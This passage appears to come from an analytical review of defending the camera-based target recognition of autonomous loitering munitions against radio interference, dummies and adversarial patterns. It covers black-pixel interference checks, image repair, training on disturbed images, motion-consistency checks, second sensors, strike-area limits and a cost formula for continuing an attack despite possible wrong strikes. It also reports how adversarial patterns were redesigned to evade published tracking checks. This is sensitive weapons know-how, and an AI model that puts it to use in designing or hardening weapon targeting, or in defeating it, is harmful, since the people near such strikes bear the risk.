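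A false-alarm rate of 2.7% means roughly one false alarm every 1.2 seconds of undisturbed video, so the munition can't react to every alarm. The researchers argue that errors rarely persist from frame to frame. They calculate a probability of about 9 in 10⁴⁸ that interference would escape detection in all 30 frames of one second. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but a signal that couples weakly from one direction could escape detection in many consecutive frames.

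A defender may also need far fewer than 30 frames. If the munition discards every flagged frame and applies the earlier test of three detections in five frames, a false target would pass in only about 2% of 20-second exposures, even if every disturbed frame contained one. The method is still very useful at that rate, although bursts of errors would raise it.

The tests leave some doubt about how the method would work in a munition. Camera makers rarely give users access to the black pixels, so the researchers imitated those pixels by covering ordinary ones with opaque material. They also measured false alarms in a quiet laboratory, whereas a munition may fly past several jammers that don't affect its picture. And they didn't test the IMX477, the sensor in the parts list for Russia's V2U drone.

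A sensor manufacturer could build the check into its products or give customers access to the black pixels. Zhang and colleagues report that a leading manufacturer confirmed this was feasible. An army that buys commercial sensors through intermediaries probably couldn't request such a change, but it would benefit if the check became a standard feature.

A defender could respond with a weaker signal, but that would also change the picture less. In the tests, the black pixels reacted even when the coloured bands were barely visible. A defender could instead use a dummy tank, a printed pattern or a projected image, which the check can't detect because they leave the black pixels dark.

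### Repairing the picture and retraining the detector

Zhang and colleagues note in their study of rainbow bands that a camera's image signal processor cleans up sensor noise but doesn't undo the effects of injected signals. A designer therefore needs separate software to repair the picture.

In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple repair for missing rows. They used software to delete between 10% and 50% of the rows from 495 photographs, then gave the results to an image classifier. To isolate the effect of the false colours that missing rows cause, they made one set of pictures with those colours and another without them. The false colours accounted for about 74% of the loss in accuracy.

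One repair replaces each missing pixel with the median of the values around it. This restored some of the lost accuracy, but less as more rows went missing. Zhang and colleagues describe another version that discards part of the picture instead and keeps at least about 80% of a model's original performance.

The 74% figure suggests an even cheaper measure. A receiver that left a gap for each missing row, instead of moving later rows up, would avoid most of the damage, at least if detectors respond as this classifier did. It would need to know which rows were missing, and it couldn't repair specks or rainbow bands.

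A designer can also train the detector on disturbed pictures. In their simulation study, Zhang and colleagues used 70% of 1,000 ordinary photographs for training and the rest for testing. They compared training on undisturbed pictures with training on pictures that had simulated coloured bands. The table gives mean average precision, the combined score for detectors.

| Detector | Undisturbed pictures, no extra training | Bands, no extra training | Bands, after training on undisturbed pictures | Bands, after training on bands |
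|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training detectors on pictures with interference bands recovered between a fifth and a third of the performance each had lost to the bands. This training adds no weight to the munition, and simulating each picture took about half a second, compared with 96 seconds to set up and photograph real interference.

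The researchers used simulated bands for both training and testing, so the gain against real interference could be smaller. The scores don't show whether the trained detectors reported fewer false objects or found more real ones. The study also didn't report how these detectors performed on undisturbed pictures, where such training can reduce accuracy. A defender's obvious response is to use a disturbance that the training pictures didn't include.

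### Making a target persist and move plausibly

Requiring a target to appear in several frames adds little delay. Five frames at 30 frames per second take a sixth of a second, during which a munition flying at 40 metres per second covers about 7 metres. A two-second requirement uses up 80 metres, which is acceptable if recognition starts at a kilometre but a large share of the remaining distance if it starts at 200 metres. A longer requirement also rejects more real targets that flicker in and out of detection.

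The software can also check whether the target moves in the image as a real object would. A parked truck's image doubles in width each time the munition halves its distance to the truck, and it shifts with the surrounding ground when the munition turns. A purple band doesn't grow or shift in these ways, and a ghost from a projector drifts in the wrong direction. The munition already has the motion sensors this check needs.

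Designers can make a false shape jump by starting each frame at a slightly unpredictable moment. Jiang and colleagues say that varying the timing can limit an attacker to disrupting detection rather than controlling it. They rate this defense as only moderately robust because researchers have found ways to follow some timing sequences that look random but aren't.

An opponent who knows the checks can sometimes design an attack that evades them. Xie and colleagues ran videos of their umbrella patterns through three published checks. One, PercepGuard, tests whether the last ten boxes moved like a pedestrian. On average it caught 60.7% of the original patterns, but only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned them to produce plausible movement. The redesign hardly weakened the attack on most trackers and strengthened it on one.

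VOGUES compares the tracker's bounding box with the output of a separate object detector and checks the person's pose. It caught 88.8% of the original patterns and 52.4% of the redesigned ones, but also raised an alarm for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. VisionGuard checks for unexpected changes in the drone's own movement. It missed the pattern at every setting tested.

These results are less worrying for a munition's designer than they look, because the researchers knew how the trackers worked and their pattern was a solid object that stayed in view. Published radio attacks on CMOS cameras can't hold a chosen shape still from a distance, so a persistence check should reject many of the false targets they cause.

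Checking whether a detection's position, apparent size and movement change as a real object's would won't reject every false target. If interference repeatedly makes a detector label a shed as a truck, the false truck passes these checks because the shed is a real object. A dummy tank passes for the same reason.

The tracker's memory also matters, but a longer memory doesn't always make a munition safer. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that a tracker with a long memory smooths out errors in single frames but can carry a corrupted memory forward. A tracker that links detections afresh in each frame recovers more easily.

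### Adding a second sensor

PercepGuard takes both the object's class and its movement from the same camera, so one attack can falsify both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) avoids this by taking the movement from a second sensor. The study considers explosive boats disguised as pleasure craft. A camera on shore identifies the type of boat, and radar measurements show whether it moves as that type normally does.

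Reifschneider added simulated attacks to recorded tracks of harmless boats. A check on how fast a boat was closing on the protected site caught 94% to 95% of direct attacks made at 15 to 20 knots by boats that looked recreational, while a check on speed alone caught 12%. Together the two checks raised false alarms for 4.9% of harmless encounters, but for 12.3% of those with recreational craft, the type an attacker would most likely imitate.

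The tracks came from ships' radio position reports instead of radar, so real error rates could be higher. The method is also little help to a munition looking for parked vehicles, because a real truck and a dummy both stand still. But using two different kinds of sensor still makes sense, because one disturbance is less likely to falsify the readings of both in the same way.

For a munition, the second sensor would more likely be a thermal camera. As an invented example, suppose interference causes a false target in 10% of frames from the ordinary camera and 1% of frames from the thermal camera, and that the errors are independent. If the software requires both cameras to report a target, false targets fall to 0.1% of frames, and fewer still if the two reported positions have to match.

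This requirement also rejects some real targets. If each camera detects a real truck in 80% of frames, both detect it in only 64%. The truck's chance of passing a three-in-five test then falls from 94% to 75%. A truck with a cold engine would have an even lower chance.

Requiring two cameras to agree on a target makes a munition harder to deceive but easier to blind. Radio interference can reach both cameras through their wires, and the review by Jiang and colleagues lists a 2022 attack on a thermal imaging sensor. Putting matching false trucks in both pictures would be very hard, but a defender who spoils either picture can stop the munition from confirming any target. Heating a dummy tank is a much simpler way to deceive both cameras than controlling them by radio.

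A thermal camera generally costs more than an ordinary one, a serious drawback for a munition that an army buys in large numbers and uses once. A motion sensor or altimeter already on board costs nothing extra and can at least help check whether the target's apparent size fits its distance.

### Limiting where the munition may strike

The designer can program the munition to ignore targets outside a set area. If false targets are equally likely anywhere in a 10-square-kilometre search area and the munition may strike in only 1 square kilometre of it, the munition will ignore nine in ten false targets on average. This limit needs no extra hardware and can keep the munition away from homes whatever the detector reports.

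The area limit also excludes real targets that have left the area since it was drawn. It works best for a depot or a bridge approach and worst for moving vehicles. A defender who learned the area from a captured munition could keep vehicles out of it and put dummies inside.

The munition also has to track its position. If it does this by matching the ground against stored images, it depends on the same camera that the interference disturbs. A cautious designer would shrink the allowed area as the position becomes less certain, but eventually the munition would have nowhere left to strike.

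### Stopping or continuing under interference

A munition that detects interference can stop its attack or carry on. If it always stops, a defender can prevent the attack with crude interference, without creating a false target, controlling the picture or knowing anything about the detector.

If the detector is sensitive, a munition that stops whenever its black pixels react would be vulnerable to weaker interference, and therefore from farther away, than one without the protection. Ordinary jammers might also stop it by accident.

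If the munition continues, it may dive at a false target. The choice depends on how bad that would be compared with the value of a hit. Suppose that a share r of munitions would hit a real target if they continued and a share f would hit something else. If V is the value of a hit and C is the harm of a wrong strike, continuing is better when

r × V > f × C

Suppose that 40% of the munitions that continue an attack would hit a real target and 20% would strike the wrong thing. Continuing is then better than stopping only if a wrong strike does less than twice as much harm as a hit does good. An army attacking vehicles in open country might accept that risk, but it should stop the attack near homes.

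Ideally, the munition would stop only when its detector was wrong, but software is much worse at recognising detector errors than interference. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an object detector's internal activity for signs of error. Its strongest version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when set to catch half the errors and 76% when set to catch 95%. At the higher setting, a munition that stopped at every alarm would rarely attack anything.

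As a compromise, the munition could keep following a target it had found before the interference began, but start no new tracks until the interference ended. In the last second of a dive, it could steer towards the target's predicted position without using the picture. A parked truck would still be there, and the prediction could allow for most of the roughly 10 metres that a truck moving at 10 metres per second would travel.

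This removes most of the benefit of a late false detection. The defender would have to start the interference before the munition found anything and keep it on, which needs more range and gives the enemy more time to find the emitter. A munition that can't start a track while the signal lasts could climb, wait and try again, or fly to coordinates that a person approved before launch. The interference would then only delay the attack, unless the munition ran out of fuel.

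### Software updates

The evidence on updates comes from laboratory studies and is mixed. Training on coloured bands made detectors more robust, and patterns made for one tracker usually worked poorly on another. But a published check can lose most of its value once an opponent designs against it, as the redesigned umbrella showed. None of these studies followed an attacker and a defender through several rounds of changes.

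The rest is inference. Updates probably favour the designer when the weakness is in the software. The designer can put a new detector into every munition that leaves the factory, while the defender has to capture one, read its software and search for a new pattern. Small random differences between munitions would slow the defender further, because a pattern tuned to one might fail on the next.

Software updates help much less with hardware weaknesses, because they can't shorten a cable or add a shield. Munitions already in storage keep the sensors they were built with. If the defender only wants to corrupt the image, a signal that works on one production batch may keep working until that batch is used up. Jiang and colleagues also classify the protections that remove or block entry points as hardware changes.

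The designer also learns little from failures. A munition that flies without a radio link sends back no video, so the designer may not know whether it missed because of interference, a dummy or a steering fault. The defender has the wreck and can see where it fell, but usually can't see the detector's output. To learn what its updates should fix, an army may have to put a transmitter back on some of its munitions, which makes them easier to detect.
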